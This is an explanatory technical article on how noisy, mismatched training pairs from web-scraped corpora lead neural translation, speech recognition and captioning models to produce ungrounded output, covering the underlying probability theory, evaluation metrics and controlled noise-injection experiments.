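# How noisy paired training data produces ungrounded output in translation, speech recognition and image description

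## Paired data, mismatched pairs and ungrounded output

Conditional generation is the production of an output sequence from a given input, such as a translation from a sentence, a transcript from a recording, or a caption from a photograph. Neural networks learn to do this from pairs, each made up of an input, called the source, and a text that is supposed to be the right output for it, called the target. The networks need millions of pairs, so developers mostly collect them from the web automatically, and many of the pairs do not match. Models trained on such data sometimes write fluent text that has no basis in the input, which researchers call a hallucination, or ungrounded output.

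### From input to text

Most of these systems have an encoder and a decoder, connected by cross-attention. The encoder turns the source into a series of numerical vectors, roughly one for each word of a sentence or each short slice of a recording. The decoder then writes the output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, it gives each of the encoder's vectors a weight and takes the weighted average. A translator that is about to write "pizzas" should put most of the weight on the vector for the German *Pizzen*, but the design doesn't guarantee that it will.

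Write x for the source and y₁, y₂, …, y_L for the tokens of an output. The model gives the whole output the probability

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{L} P(y_k \mid y_{<k},\, x)$$

where y_{<k} stands for all the tokens before the k-th. Each factor depends on the source and also on the text so far, and the text so far is often enough for a good guess. After "thanks for", the word "watching" is likely whatever the recording contains. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, call its decoder an "audio-conditional language model", and the phrase fits translators and captioners too if one changes the first word.

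Training goes through the target token by token. *How to Learn in a Noisy World?* (Meng, Wu and Monz, 2024) describes the ideal prediction at each position as one that puts all the probability on the next token in the target. The penalty grows as the model's probability for that token shrinks. This training method, called teacher forcing, uses the earlier part of the target as context at every step, even where the model would have chosen other words. It treats the target as correct, so a wrong target supplies both wrong context and wrong answers.

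In use, the model has no target and has to continue from its own earlier tokens. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, note in passing that their translation models trained on "a perfect prefix" but had to produce test translations without one. This gap is called exposure bias, and because of it one bad token can lead to more.

The two common ways to choose tokens are greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, and beam search, which extends several partial outputs at once and keeps those with the highest total probability. Radford and colleagues used five beams for long recordings because greedy decoding fell into repetitive loops more often. With either method, the output ends only when the model produces a special end token. A translation model should produce it after the last word of the sentence,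 and a speech recogniser given a silent recording should produce it before any words.

### Where the pairs come from

Weak supervision is training on pairs that software has collected and nobody has checked. It makes much larger datasets possible. Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of audio, while an earlier project that pooled seven existing speech datasets had 5,140 hours. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a review of the field, credits the scale and variety of Whisper's data for its robustness to accents and background noise. The damage done by bad pairs therefore has to be considered alongside the benefits of the collections that contain them.

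Training data for translation is often collected by software that searches the web for pairs of sentences with the same meaning. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) describes three large collections built this way. CCAligned starts from web pages whose addresses differ only in a language code, splits them into lines, and matches the lines with LASER, a model that gives sentences of similar meaning similar vectors in any language. WikiMatrix uses the same kind of matching on Wikipedia and contains 135 million sentence pairs. ParaCrawl, which concentrates on European languages, uses its own matching tools and then a filter for noisy pairs. All three rely on a measure of similarity instead of a translator's judgement, so they can pair sentences that are closely similar but aren't translations of each other.

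Speech datasets rely heavily on subtitled video. Whisper's developers cut each recording into 30-second segments and paired each segment with the part of the transcript that fell within it, which works only if the timestamps are right. They also tried to remove transcripts generated by other speech recognisers, using clues such as text all in capitals. More recent datasets have included machine-generated transcripts. Chen, Takamichi and colleagues (2026), in *YODAS v3*, gathered 1.1 million hours of YouTube audio in 147 languages and found that manual subtitles covered only 3.7% of it. They used YouTube's automatic subtitles for the rest. These automatic subtitles are pseudo-labels, which means they are generated by one model and used to train another.

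Images on the web often carry alt-text, which the page's author supplies in case the image cannot load. *LAION-5B* (2022) extracted images and their alt-text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It then scored each pair with CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, and dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28. This removed about 90% of the candidates and left 5.85 billion, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). CLIP was itself trained on some 400 million pairs from the web, and raw pairs of this sort tend to include text unrelated to the image, boilerplate and spam, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

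### How a pair goes wrong

Sometimes the target has almost nothing to do with the source. Kreutzer and colleagues found the English phrase "A map of the arrondissements of Paris" paired with a Kongo sentence that means roughly "Paris is the capital of France." Both mention Paris, which may be why the software matched them, but neither translates any part of the other. Researchers call such pairs misaligned when the error comes from how sentences or timestamps were matched.

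A partly matching target is harder to spot. In ParaCrawl, Meng and colleagues found "Alcohol poisoning is the biggest cause of death" paired with a Dutch sentence that gives hunting as the biggest cause. The rest of the pair is a fair translation, so most of what a model learns from it is right. Speech data has a similar problem because subtitles often aren't word-for-word transcripts. *Refining Transcripts With TV Subtitles by Prompt-Based Weakly Supervised Training of ASR* (2025) compared Flemish television subtitles with verbatim transcripts of the same programmes and found a word error rate (explained below) of 34.3%.

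Other targets translate the source and then add to it. One English source in the collection of Kreutzer and colleagues is "Ask a question". Its Turkish target begins with *Soru sor*, which is the whole translation, and continues with three more words, probably the next item on a web menu. Image captions can also add information that the image lacks. *BLIP* (2022), which describes a system for cleaning web captions, includes one that reads "from bridge near my house", but a photograph can't show whose house is near the bridge. Models can learn to make such additions. Many of Whisper's training transcripts included the speaker's name, which 30 seconds of audio rarely reveal. Early versions therefore supplied plausible names that were almost always wrong, until Radford and colleagues briefly retrained them on transcripts without names.

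In an untranslated pair, the target is a copy of the source. Khayrallah and Koehn trace these pairs to navigation menus and copyright notices, which site owners often leave in the original language on an otherwise translated page.

Other pairs contain text in the wrong language. Among pairs labelled as English and German, Kreutzer and colleagues found two lines of a German poem about a werewolf, one of them where the English should have been. A model trained on this pair gets German as an example of English.

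The last kind of mismatch occurs in audio, when words are paired with silence, music or noise. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), which describes a French-led collection, reports that YouTube subtitles often end with an unspoken credit, such as "subtitled by" and a name. The team deleted these lines because they had seen Whisper, which was trained on similar material, output a subtitle credit to the amara.org community when the input was only silence. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) reports that Whisper produced the same credit in a test on some 300,000 sound files without speech. "Thanks for watching" made up about a tenth of the hallucinations.

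Whisper's developers kept some segments without speech in the training data and gave the model a special token to mark them, but they report that the token's probability alone was not enough to tell silence from speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) attributes the ungrounded output to silent or noisy segments paired with arbitrary text. The subtitle credits make that explanation likely, though an output's wording alone cannot prove which pairs caused it.

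### What counts as a hallucination

The most widely used definitions for translation come from Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*. A detached hallucination is fluent but unrelated to the source. In their example, a model translated a German sentence meaning that one can only detect something if the checks are more rigorous into English that began "blood alone moves the wheel of history" and ended with the privilege of fighting. An oscillatory hallucination is an inadequate translation that repeats the same words or phrases. Given a German sentence about production reaching 30 million pizzas in 1995, a model wrote that "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades", then added two more clauses built on "has been in". Both examples come from small models that the researchers trained for experiments with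 noisy data.

Translations can be detached from their source text to different degrees. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, had professional translators label 3,415 German–English translations that looked suspect. The translators found 294 hallucinations, of which 118 were fully detached, 90 strongly but not fully detached, and 86 oscillatory. In one strongly detached case, a complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm was translated as a remark on a hotel in the centre of Stockholm, which kept only the city from the original.

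Hallucination here means output that is unfaithful to the input, whether or not it is true. *MOSEL* (2024), a catalogue of European speech data, distinguishes this meaning, used in speech recognition, from the one common in work on chatbots, where "hallucination" usually means a departure from real facts. The Kongo sentence about Paris is true, but it would still be a hallucination as a translation of "A map of the arrondissements of Paris". A faithful translation of a false sentence is not a hallucination, even though it is false.

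Ungrounded output is harder to separate from ordinary mistakes. When a recogniser hears "the sky" and writes "this guy", Barański and colleagues treat the error separately from hallucination because the similar sounds explain it. Radford and colleagues also separate confusions of similar-sounding words, which declined steadily as their models grew, from "complete hallucination", where the transcript is unrelated to the audio. In translation, Guerreiro and colleagues exclude a wrongly translated name because they consider it a failed attempt to render something in the source. Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, include it because they count any span of words that the source does not support, whether the model has added it ("happily", where the source has no such word) or distorted it ("Jerry" for "Mike"). Rates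 from the two schemes are therefore not comparable. The broader scheme includes the small additions that models might be expected to learn from partly matching pairs, but it is also harder to apply. Zhou's three annotators reached only moderate agreement on which words to mark.

Recordings without speech avoid the difficulty, since the correct transcript is empty and any word is an invention.

### Scores, and what an average hides

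BLEU, the usual score for translation, counts how many short word sequences an output shares with a human reference translation and deducts points for outputs that are too short. It runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The German–English system that Khayrallah and Koehn trained on clean data scored 27.2.

The standard measure for speech recognition is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words in a transcript divided by the number of words in the reference. Lower is better. If the reference is "look at the sky tonight" and the output is "look at this guy tonight", two of five words are wrong and the WER is 40%. The rate can exceed 100% because a transcript can contain any number of inserted words. The character error rate (CER) is calculated the same way, but with characters instead of words. It suits languages such as Japanese, Thai and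 Khmer, which do not put spaces between words.

All three measures pool errors over a test set, so a fabricated sentence counts only as a number of wrong words. Suppose a test has 1,000 recordings of ten words each. One recogniser gets 300 words wrong, scattered across the set. Another gets 290 scattered words wrong and replaces one whole recording with an invented ten-word sentence. Both have a WER of 3%. BLEU dilutes fabrications in the same way, and Zhou and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which it tracked faithfulness poorly. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, others had reported hallucination rates of 0.2% to 2% for translation systems on familiar kinds of text, which is low enough to have little effect on a corpus-wide score.

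Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, measured Whisper large-v3 at 3.5% WER on LibriSpeech, a standard test of read English. The same model wrote words on 61.9% of 42 clips that contained only room noise. The figure is 100% if a stray full stop counts as output, so it matters which of the two a study reports. WER cannot measure this problem because it divides by the length of the reference, which is zero when there is no speech. For such audio, *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) therefore simply checks whether the model emits any text.

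An average can also make a model look worse than it is on most clips. One Malay version of Whisper had a word error rate of 60.7% on real Malaysian speech. When Zolkepli removed the roughly 1% of clips on which the model had repeated a token six or more times in a row, the rate fell to 33.9%.

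## What likelihood training learns from mismatched pairs

Even a perfectly trained model would write ungrounded text if its training data contained mismatched pairs. The standard training loss is lowest when the model gives every target a probability equal to its frequency in the data, including targets that don't match their sources.

### The data as a mixture

Suppose that a fraction e of the pairs are mismatched. For a source x, the targets in the data then follow the distribution

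$$p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x) = (1-e)\,p_{\text{clean}}(y \mid x) + e\,p_{\text{noise}}(y \mid x)$$

where p_clean describes the outputs that competent translators, transcribers or caption writers would produce for x, and p_noise describes the wrong targets. Statisticians call this Huber contamination. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, use the same formula for garbled text in the training data of language models.

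Teacher forcing charges the model −log P for each token of the target, and the charges add up to −log P(y | x) for the whole target. The average charge over the data is the cross-entropy, or log loss, and it has two parts:

$$-\sum_y p_{\text{data}}\log P \;=\; -\sum_y p_{\text{data}}\log p_{\text{data}} \;+\; \sum_y p_{\text{data}}\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}}{P}$$

The first part depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is never negative, because log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, and it is zero only when P equals p_data. A model therefore reaches the lowest possible loss only by reproducing the whole mixture, including the noise. A larger network or more data of the same kind brings the model closer to that mixture, so neither removes the noise.

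If such a model sampled its outputs at random, a fraction e of them would be noise. Translation and speech recognition systems usually search for the most likely output instead, and the result depends on whether the noise consists of a few repeated sentences or many different ones.

### When a noise sentence becomes the likeliest output

For example, a training set might contain 160,000 clean pairs and 21,000 mismatched ones, whose targets are 21 sentences, each repeated 1,000 times with unrelated sources. These sizes come from an experiment by Raunak and colleagues. The noise rate e is 21,000 / 181,000, or 11.6%. Because the noise is independent of the source, a perfectly trained model gives each of the 21 sentences a probability of 1,000 / 181,000, about 0.55%, whatever it is translating.

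That sounds harmless, but a correct translation has to share its probability with all the other correct translations. Its probability in the mixture is (1 − e) times its probability under p_clean, and this falls below 0.55% when p_clean gives it less than 1/160. For a translation of 20 tokens, the break-even point is an average token probability of

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{160}\right)^{1/20} \approx 0.78$$

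where the average is the geometric mean. Sixteen tokens at 0.95 and four at 0.3, where the translator has a real choice of words, already fall short. If every correct translation is below the threshold, a search for the likeliest output returns one of the 21 noise sentences. Longer sentences are more exposed, because the break-even average rises to 0.88 for 40 tokens. For ten tokens it is only 0.60.

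If the 21,000 bad targets are all different, the noise rate is the same, and random draws still produce noise about one time in nine. But each noise sentence now has a probability of only 1 in 181,000. A 20-token translation is more probable than that unless its average token probability is below 0.55, so in practice no single noise sentence is the most probable output.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, give a general version of this argument. If a source has N equally likely good outputs and the noise consists of M equally likely bad ones, a bad output is the likeliest when

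$$\frac{e}{M} > \frac{1-e}{N}$$

In the illustration, a bad output becomes more likely than any single good one once a sentence has more than 160 equally good translations. With 10 bad outputs and 20 good ones, this happens only if noise makes up more than a third of the data. For the abstract of a scientific paper, which Yoshida and colleagues suppose could be written in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, a noise rate of about 8 × 10⁻³⁰ is enough.

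Yoshida and colleagues' measurements suggest that a translation's probability could realistically fall below the 0.55% in the illustration. They searched exhaustively for the single most likely output of a Chinese–English translation model. For three short sentences, these outputs were "Now I'm your family" at 8%, "The remains of eight victims were never found" at 0.69%, and "Needs a lot of water" at 0.21%. A noise sentence at 0.55% would have been more likely than the third and almost as likely as the second. For 57.7% of the test sentences, the most likely output was empty. Noise cannot explain every such case, though. A story-writing model's most likely output was empty for 28.7% of inputs, and they attributed this to model error because its training stories were much cleaner.

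The number of acceptable outputs should matter as much as the noise rate, and comparing tasks supports this. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (2022) finds that translation models spread their probability over many outputs and get worse with wide beams, whereas models for grammar correction, a less uncertain task, do not. By the same reasoning, a noise sentence should rarely be more probable than the correct transcript of clear speech, which has few acceptable variants. Image captioning should be more vulnerable, because people can describe a photograph in many ways.

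Beam search is not exhaustive, which gives some protection. Greedy decoding immediately rejects a noise sentence whose first word has a probability of 0.55%, because an ordinary first word is more probable. A wider beam may keep that word long enough for the high probability of the remaining words to compensate. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) reports this effect with untranslated pairs, which made up 1.1% to 2.0% of the training data in the two collections checked. The English–French model copied the source in 2.6% of its outputs with greedy decoding and in 3.5% with a beam of 20. The paper points out that even a model that matched the data perfectly might return the copy if no single good translation were more probable than the copy.

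Whisper also hallucinated more with a wider beam search. When Barański and colleagues added sounds before or after speech recordings, 28.2% of transcripts contained hallucinations with a beam of five, against 19.5% with a beam of one. Their figures imply that repetitive loops stayed at about 15% of transcripts at both widths. Stock phrases such as "thanks for watching" rose from about 5% to 15% with the wider beam, as one would expect if a wider search finds sentences that were frequent in training.

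### How a few tokens displace the source

The mixture also determines how a model continues a text that it has begun. Let w_k be the probability that an output is noise, given the source and the tokens before position k. The ideal next-token prediction is then

$$P(y_k \mid y_{<k}, x) = (1-w_k)\,p_{\text{clean}}(y_k \mid y_{<k}, x) + w_k\,p_{\text{noise}}(y_k \mid y_{<k})$$

The second term does not contain x, because this kind of noise has nothing to do with the source. Bayes' rule gives the weight w_k in the form of odds:

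$$\frac{w_k}{1-w_k} = \frac{e}{1-e}\prod_{j<k}\frac{p_{\text{noise}}(y_j \mid y_{<j})}{p_{\text{clean}}(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x)}$$

Each token multiplies the odds by its probability as noise divided by its probability as part of a correct translation.

In the illustration, w starts at 11.6%. Suppose that the 21 noise sentences all begin with different words, and that each of their tokens has a probability of 0.1% under the distribution of correct translations. The first token of a noise sentence has a probability of 1/21 under p_noise, which is about 48 times as high, so w rises to 86%. The rest of the noise sentence is then certain under p_noise, so the second token raises w to 99.98%. From then on, the best prediction is the next word of the noise sentence, and the source makes almost no difference to it.

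Correct tokens have the opposite effect, since they are much more likely in a translation than in noise. A common opening word is also fairly safe. If the noise sentence begins with "the", and a tenth of correct translations do too, w falls to about 6%. It then rises only if the second word is less expected.

With 21,000 different noise sentences, the continuation is no longer fixed, but the source loses its influence just as fast. Suppose an unrelated word has a probability of 5% in ordinary English and 0.1% in a correct translation. Two such words raise w to 99.7%, and the model then continues like a general model of English. A search is therefore unlikely to select varied noise from the start, but training on that noise still teaches the model to continue fluently without the source once an output has gone wrong.

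Trained networks can come close to this calculation. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers, the type of network used in most current machine translation systems, on artificial sequences from a mixture of three families of random processes. The ideal predictor weights each family by how well it fits the sequence so far. After four tokens, the losses of two four-layer transformers exceeded the ideal predictor's by only 0.0052 and 0.0025 bits.

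The English–French model of Ott and colleagues behaved much the same way. It gave the first word of a copied source a probability close to the rate of copies in the training data, but after three copied words it continued the copy with near certainty. The model had stopped translating but was still using the source, since copying depends on it. The same formula covers this case if p_noise may depend on x.

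Noise does little damage to a model's predictions on other text when the first few tokens of the noise are enough to identify it. Ru and colleagues trained small language models on web text mixed with random tokens, and even when the random tokens made up 20% of the data, the loss on clean text rose by only about 1%. A model can use the preceding tokens to predict whether random tokens or ordinary words will come next. Mismatched targets are harder to separate in this way because they are often ordinary sentences, and the first token of an output has no earlier output words from which to predict it.

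Models can stop relying on the source for other reasons. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a translation model on medical text and tested it on other subjects. After the first few tokens, the model gave random English sentences nearly the same token probabilities as correct translations. They had added no mismatched pairs to the training data and link the behaviour to exposure bias, so the behaviour alone does not prove that noisy data caused it.

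### Why log loss gives noise so much weight

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, blame the log loss itself. The charge −log P has no upper limit, so a model that gives a single reference a probability of zero has an infinite loss, however good its other predictions are. They contrast this with the total variation distance, which adds up the differences between two distributions:

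$$\mathrm{TV}(p_{\text{data}}, P) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \left|\,p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x)\,\right|$$

It lies between 0 and 1. For two distributions without any overlap it is 1.

In the illustration, a model could translate perfectly but give each of the 21 noise sentences a probability of one in a billion. Its log loss would be about 1.7 per pair higher (in natural logarithms) than that of a model that reproduces the mixture. Lowering those probabilities to one in a billion billion would make no practical difference to the model's output, but would raise the excess to 4.1. The total variation distance from the mixture, however, is 0.116 in both cases, which is the noise rate.

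Log loss also produces larger updates than total variation during training. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, compare the updates that the two measures produce for a single pair. Under log loss, the update is proportional to one divided by the model's probability for the target. Under total variation, it is proportional to one divided by the target's probability in the data, and it is zero once the model's probability reaches the data probability. If a model gives a noise sentence 0.01% where the data give it 0.55%, the factor is 10,000 under log loss and 181 under total variation. The true data probability is unknown in practice, so both groups train on approximations. Kang and Hashimoto call theirs loss truncation.

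Kang and Hashimoto found signs of this pressure in a dataset of news headlines, where the task is to write a headline from an article's opening. Of the 300 headlines they checked by hand, 35% contained facts that the article text did not support, such as the day of the week. The average log loss was 34.3 for these headlines and 20.5 for the rest. To lower its loss on the unsupported headlines, a model has to make dates and similar details more probable, and it will then add them to other headlines too.

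However, a sufficiently flexible model would learn the noise under total variation as well as under log loss, because a model that reproduces the mixture exactly has a total variation distance of zero. Kang and Hashimoto's demonstration uses a model that cannot reproduce the mixture, a single bell curve fitted to data with a large valid group and a small invalid one. Minimizing log loss stretches the curve over both groups and puts its peak where there is hardly any data, while minimizing total variation keeps it on the large group. The benefit for a real translation model therefore depends on how much its size or training prevents it from fitting both the clean targets and the noise.

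### What the mixture leaves out

Real networks don't reach the minimum of the loss. Ott and colleagues found that when copies were rare in the training data, their models produced too few exact copies and, in their place, partial copies, which the data did not contain. They suspect that a network, because it computes a smooth function, cannot concentrate probability on one sentence without also giving some to similar sentences. Limited capacity can also reduce the effect of wrong labels. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained small networks on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock) with many wrong answers in the data. Networks too small to store every wrong answer often gave the right answer even for mislabelled examples.

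The mixture describes the end of training, but developers usually stop earlier, so the order of learning matters. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) reports that image classifiers first learn the correct labels, and give the right answer even for many mislabelled examples, before they memorise the wrong labels. Many methods for noisy data build on this by treating examples with a low loss as clean, an assumption that *ChronoSelect* (2025) calls a cornerstone of the field. In translation, Meng and colleagues found that the losses on clean and misaligned sentences became easier to tell apart between the fifth and thirtieth pass through the data.

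Networks do not always fit correct labels first. Liu and Lu found that their networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones early in training, and they saw the same in a small network for handwritten digits. Both experiments used the whole dataset for every update, which is impractical for large collections, so the result may not apply to translation models. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) reports that image classifiers memorised human labelling mistakes more easily than random ones, because people tend to mislabel ambiguous pictures, which gives the mistakes a pattern. This matters more in practice because web mismatches follow patterns too, which makes a low loss weaker evidence that a pair is clean.

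Memorisation also stops the output from reflecting the noise rate. A network that has memorised a pair gives its target a probability near 1 for that source, whatever the mixture would assign, without necessarily affecting other sources. In Liu and Lu's experiments, networks trained with 80% wrong answers still learned the rule for modular addition. Their output barely showed it, but they answered new problems almost perfectly once the researchers filtered the weights to keep only the part that encoded the rule.

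Networks also memorise correct pairs. Raunak and colleagues measured memorisation by how much better models translated a sentence when its pair was in their training data than when it was left out. A correct but odd pair, with *mjam* repeated four times in German and "gobble" four times in English, scored 0.94. A mismatched pair, whose German sentence meant "and we had no idea where he was" and whose target read "it looks like the technological problem is solved", scored only 0.08.

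The least realistic part of the illustration is the assumption that noise is independent of the source. Meng and colleagues report that human raters scored real misaligned pairs from ParaCrawl at 3.1 out of 5 for shared meaning, while randomly shuffled pairs scored 1.2. Training on real misaligned pairs therefore still rewards a model for using the source, even as it learns to add or alter details, so its errors may be partial and hard to notice.

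The rate of noise can also vary with the kind of source. Suppose one audio segment in 1,000 is silent, and half of the silent segments have the same sign-off as their transcript. Only 0.05% of all pairs are then mismatched, but a perfectly trained recogniser gives the sign-off a probability of 50% when the input is silent. Whisper also produces a few phrases repeatedly when given sounds without speech. Barański and colleagues found that "thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of its hallucinations on such sounds, and that the ten most common texts made up more than half. A small number of mismatched pairs could cause this behaviour if most of them had audio without speech.

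## Experiments that add mismatched pairs on purpose

If mismatched pairs cause ungrounded output, adding more of them to the training data should increase it. To test this, several research groups have added a known amount of noise to a clean dataset and trained otherwise identical models with and without the noise. Comparing a noisy web collection with a clean one would not isolate the effect of mismatched pairs, because the two collections also differ in subject, style and size.

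### Raw web text and its ingredients

In the best-known early experiment, from 2018, Khayrallah and Koehn trained a neural translation system and a statistical one, the type that neural networks had recently overtaken. Statistical systems assemble a translation from short phrases and prefer those that occurred often in the training data. Both systems were trained on German–English text from European Parliament debates, news commentary and EU press releases, about 83 million tokens per language. Adding the same amount of raw text from ParaCrawl raised the statistical system's score from 24.0 to 25.2 BLEU and lowered the neural system's from 27.2 to 17.3.

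Khayrallah and Koehn checked 200 of the raw pairs by hand and accepted only 23%. In 41% the sentences were not translations of each other, in 20% both were in the same language, and in another 4% they were identical. To find out which defect did the damage, they created each kind artificially and added it alone to the clean corpus, in amounts from 5% to 100% of that corpus's size, so at most half of the training data was noise. They made misaligned pairs by shuffling the sentences on one side of the clean corpus, and untranslated pairs by copying one side to the other. For pairs with a sentence in the wrong language, they used French text from a separate collection of EU publications.

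| Added noise | Neural BLEU, 5% added | Neural BLEU, 20% added | Neural BLEU, 100% added | Statistical BLEU, 100% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned sentences | 26.5 | 26.3 | 25.3 | 23.4 |
| Scrambled word order in the source | 26.9 | 26.4 | 25.5 | 23.7 |
| Scrambled word order in the target | 27.0 | 26.4 | 26.1 | 22.9 |
| French instead of German in the source | 26.9 | 26.8 | 26.8 | 23.8 |
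| French instead of English in the target | 26.7 | 26.7 | 25.0 | 23.4 |
| English copied into the source | 27.2 | 26.7 | 26.9 | 23.5 |
| German copied into the target | 17.6 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 21.1 |
| Raw ParaCrawl | 27.4 | 24.7 | 17.3 | 25.2 |

German text in the target did far more harm than anything else. Adding German copies to the target side, equal to 5% of the clean corpus, lowered the neural system's score by almost ten points, and with larger amounts the system practically stopped translating. Shuffled sentences lowered the score by only 1.9 points even when they made up half of the data. Pairs of at most five words helped slightly in small amounts.

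Copies may also explain most of the damage from the raw web text. If 4% of the raw pairs are identical on both sides, then doubling the corpus with raw text adds copies equal to about 4% of the clean data. Artificial copies at 5% lowered the score to 17.6, close to the 17.3 of the raw text. The comparison is rough, since the 4% comes from only eight of 200 pairs, and some of those may have been English copies, which do little harm. But the raw text also contained pairs with different German sentences on the two sides, and no other artificial defect, in any amount, came close to a loss of ten points.

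### Why copies did the most harm

When the added copies equalled 20% of the clean corpus, 60% of the neural system's outputs were identical to the German source. At 10%, the outputs were closer to the source than to the English reference in 57% of cases. None of the statistical systems copied more than one test sentence.

Yoshida and colleagues derived the condition under which noise becomes the most likely output, and it explains why copies and shuffled sentences have different effects. Shuffling spreads the noise over thousands of targets, while a source has only one exact copy. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) calculates that if 1% of targets are copies, a model that fits its data perfectly gives the copy the highest probability for any source with more than 100 equally likely translations. If the number of copies equals 5% of the clean corpus, 20 translations are enough. Copying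 is also a simple rule that a model can apply to every new sentence, whereas a memorised shuffled pair affects only its own source.

When some training targets are copies of their sources, beam search, which looks for a likely output, makes the model copy more often. Ott and colleagues trained English–German models on about 270,000 pairs of news commentary that contained no copies, then replaced some of the targets with their sources. Replacing 1% of the targets lowered the BLEU score by up to 3.3 points with a beam of 20. At 10%, the score fell by more than half with every beam width they tried, and by less only with greedy decoding.

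*Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) compared beam search, which looks for the most probable output, with minimum Bayes risk decoding, which collects many translations from the model, usually by random draws, and returns the one that agrees best with the others. When the target sentence was a copy of the source in about 10% of the training pairs, beam search produced about 50% copies and minimum Bayes risk decoding fewer than 10%. This would be expected if the model gives copies a probability roughly equal to their share of the training data. Most random draws would then be real translations, so a copy would rarely agree best with the rest. The paper acknowledges that the setting is artificial, because developers can easily remove exact copies.

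Khayrallah and Koehn interpret the copying as overfitting because their models' scores on held-out text rose and then collapsed during training. But a model fits the training data better when the probability it gives to copies matches how often they occur there, and beam search may turn that better fit into worse translations.

Even when half of the target text was French, the neural system produced few outputs in French. Khayrallah and Koehn attribute this to the subject matter of the French pairs, which came from EU publications. The German sentences in the test set were more like those in the clean corpus than those in the EU publications, and the network could apparently use the source sentence to predict which kind of target to produce. It could not do this with shuffled or copied pairs, because their source sentences came from the clean corpus itself.

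### Four patterns of repetition in translation

These experiments measured translation quality but didn't count fabricated sentences. Raunak and colleagues counted them and tested whether different arrangements of noise cause different hallucinations. They started with 160,000 German–English pairs from translated talks and added 21,000 mismatched pairs, about 12% of the total. Most of the sentences in the mismatched pairs came from WMT 2014, a larger collection of parliamentary, news and web text. They trained a small transformer with 42 million parameters on each arrangement, and another on the data without added noise.

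In the "unique-unique" set, 21,000 different sources each had a different, unrelated target. The "unique-repeat" set paired each of 21 targets with 1,000 different, unrelated sources. The "repeat-unique" set paired each of 21 sources with 1,000 different, unrelated targets. The "repeat-repeat" set contained 21 mismatched pairs, each repeated 1,000 times.

The researchers then had each model translate the ordinary test set of talks and the 21 sources used for the repeated pairs, and they inspected the 21 translations by hand.

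| Noise (German to English) | BLEU on the test set of talks | BLEU on the 21 sentences | What the models wrote for the 21 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.65 | 20.59 | No hallucinations |
| Unique-unique | 33.75 | 12.90 | 33% detached hallucinations |
| Unique-repeat | 33.26 | 12.82 | 43% hallucinations, most of them verbatim training targets (38% of all outputs) |
| Repeat-unique | 34.03 | 0.55 | 76% oscillatory hallucinations |
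| Repeat-repeat | 33.89 | 0.39 | The memorised wrong target every time |

The 21 sources were not in the unique-repeat model's training data, yet for eight of them it produced one of its 21 repeated targets word for word. For a German sentence about an unpleasant situation to avoid in future, it produced "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this". The mixture predicts that a few repeated targets will have this effect. Raunak and colleagues also found that this model passed on many hallucinations when it generated training data for other models.

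With unique-unique noise, seven of the 21 translations were unrelated to the source, and none was a copy of a training target. The model translated the sentence about the unpleasant situation as "the us, in particular, is not alone".

The repeat-unique and repeat-repeat models translated sources that they had seen 1,000 times in training, so their results are little evidence of how such models handle new inputs. The repeat-repeat model had memorised the wrong pairs. Raunak and colleagues suggest that the repeat-unique model loops because training on many targets for the same source makes the decoder unstable, but they did not test this. Another possible explanation is that a source with 1,000 unrelated targets gives no information about the next word, so the model learns to predict words that are common in general. A search that keeps choosing common words easily returns to the same phrase.

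The results were weaker from English to German. Unique-unique noise produced three hallucinations in 21 translations, unique-repeat noise produced two (both training targets), and repeat-unique noise produced ten oscillations. By Fisher's exact test, a difference as large as three against none in two groups of 21 would arise by chance nearly a quarter of the time, compared with less than one time in a hundred for the seven against none from German to English. The evidence that unique mismatches cause detached hallucinations therefore comes almost entirely from the German–English model.

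### Why the test score hardly moved

None of the four noise sets changed the German–English test score by more than 0.4 points. One reason is that the test set consisted of talks, while the source sentences in the noise came from another corpus, WMT. In the unique-unique and unique-repeat data, every WMT source had a wrong target, but the talks had their correct translations. A network that recognises the style of a source can therefore limit most of the damage to one kind of text, as the results with French targets suggested.

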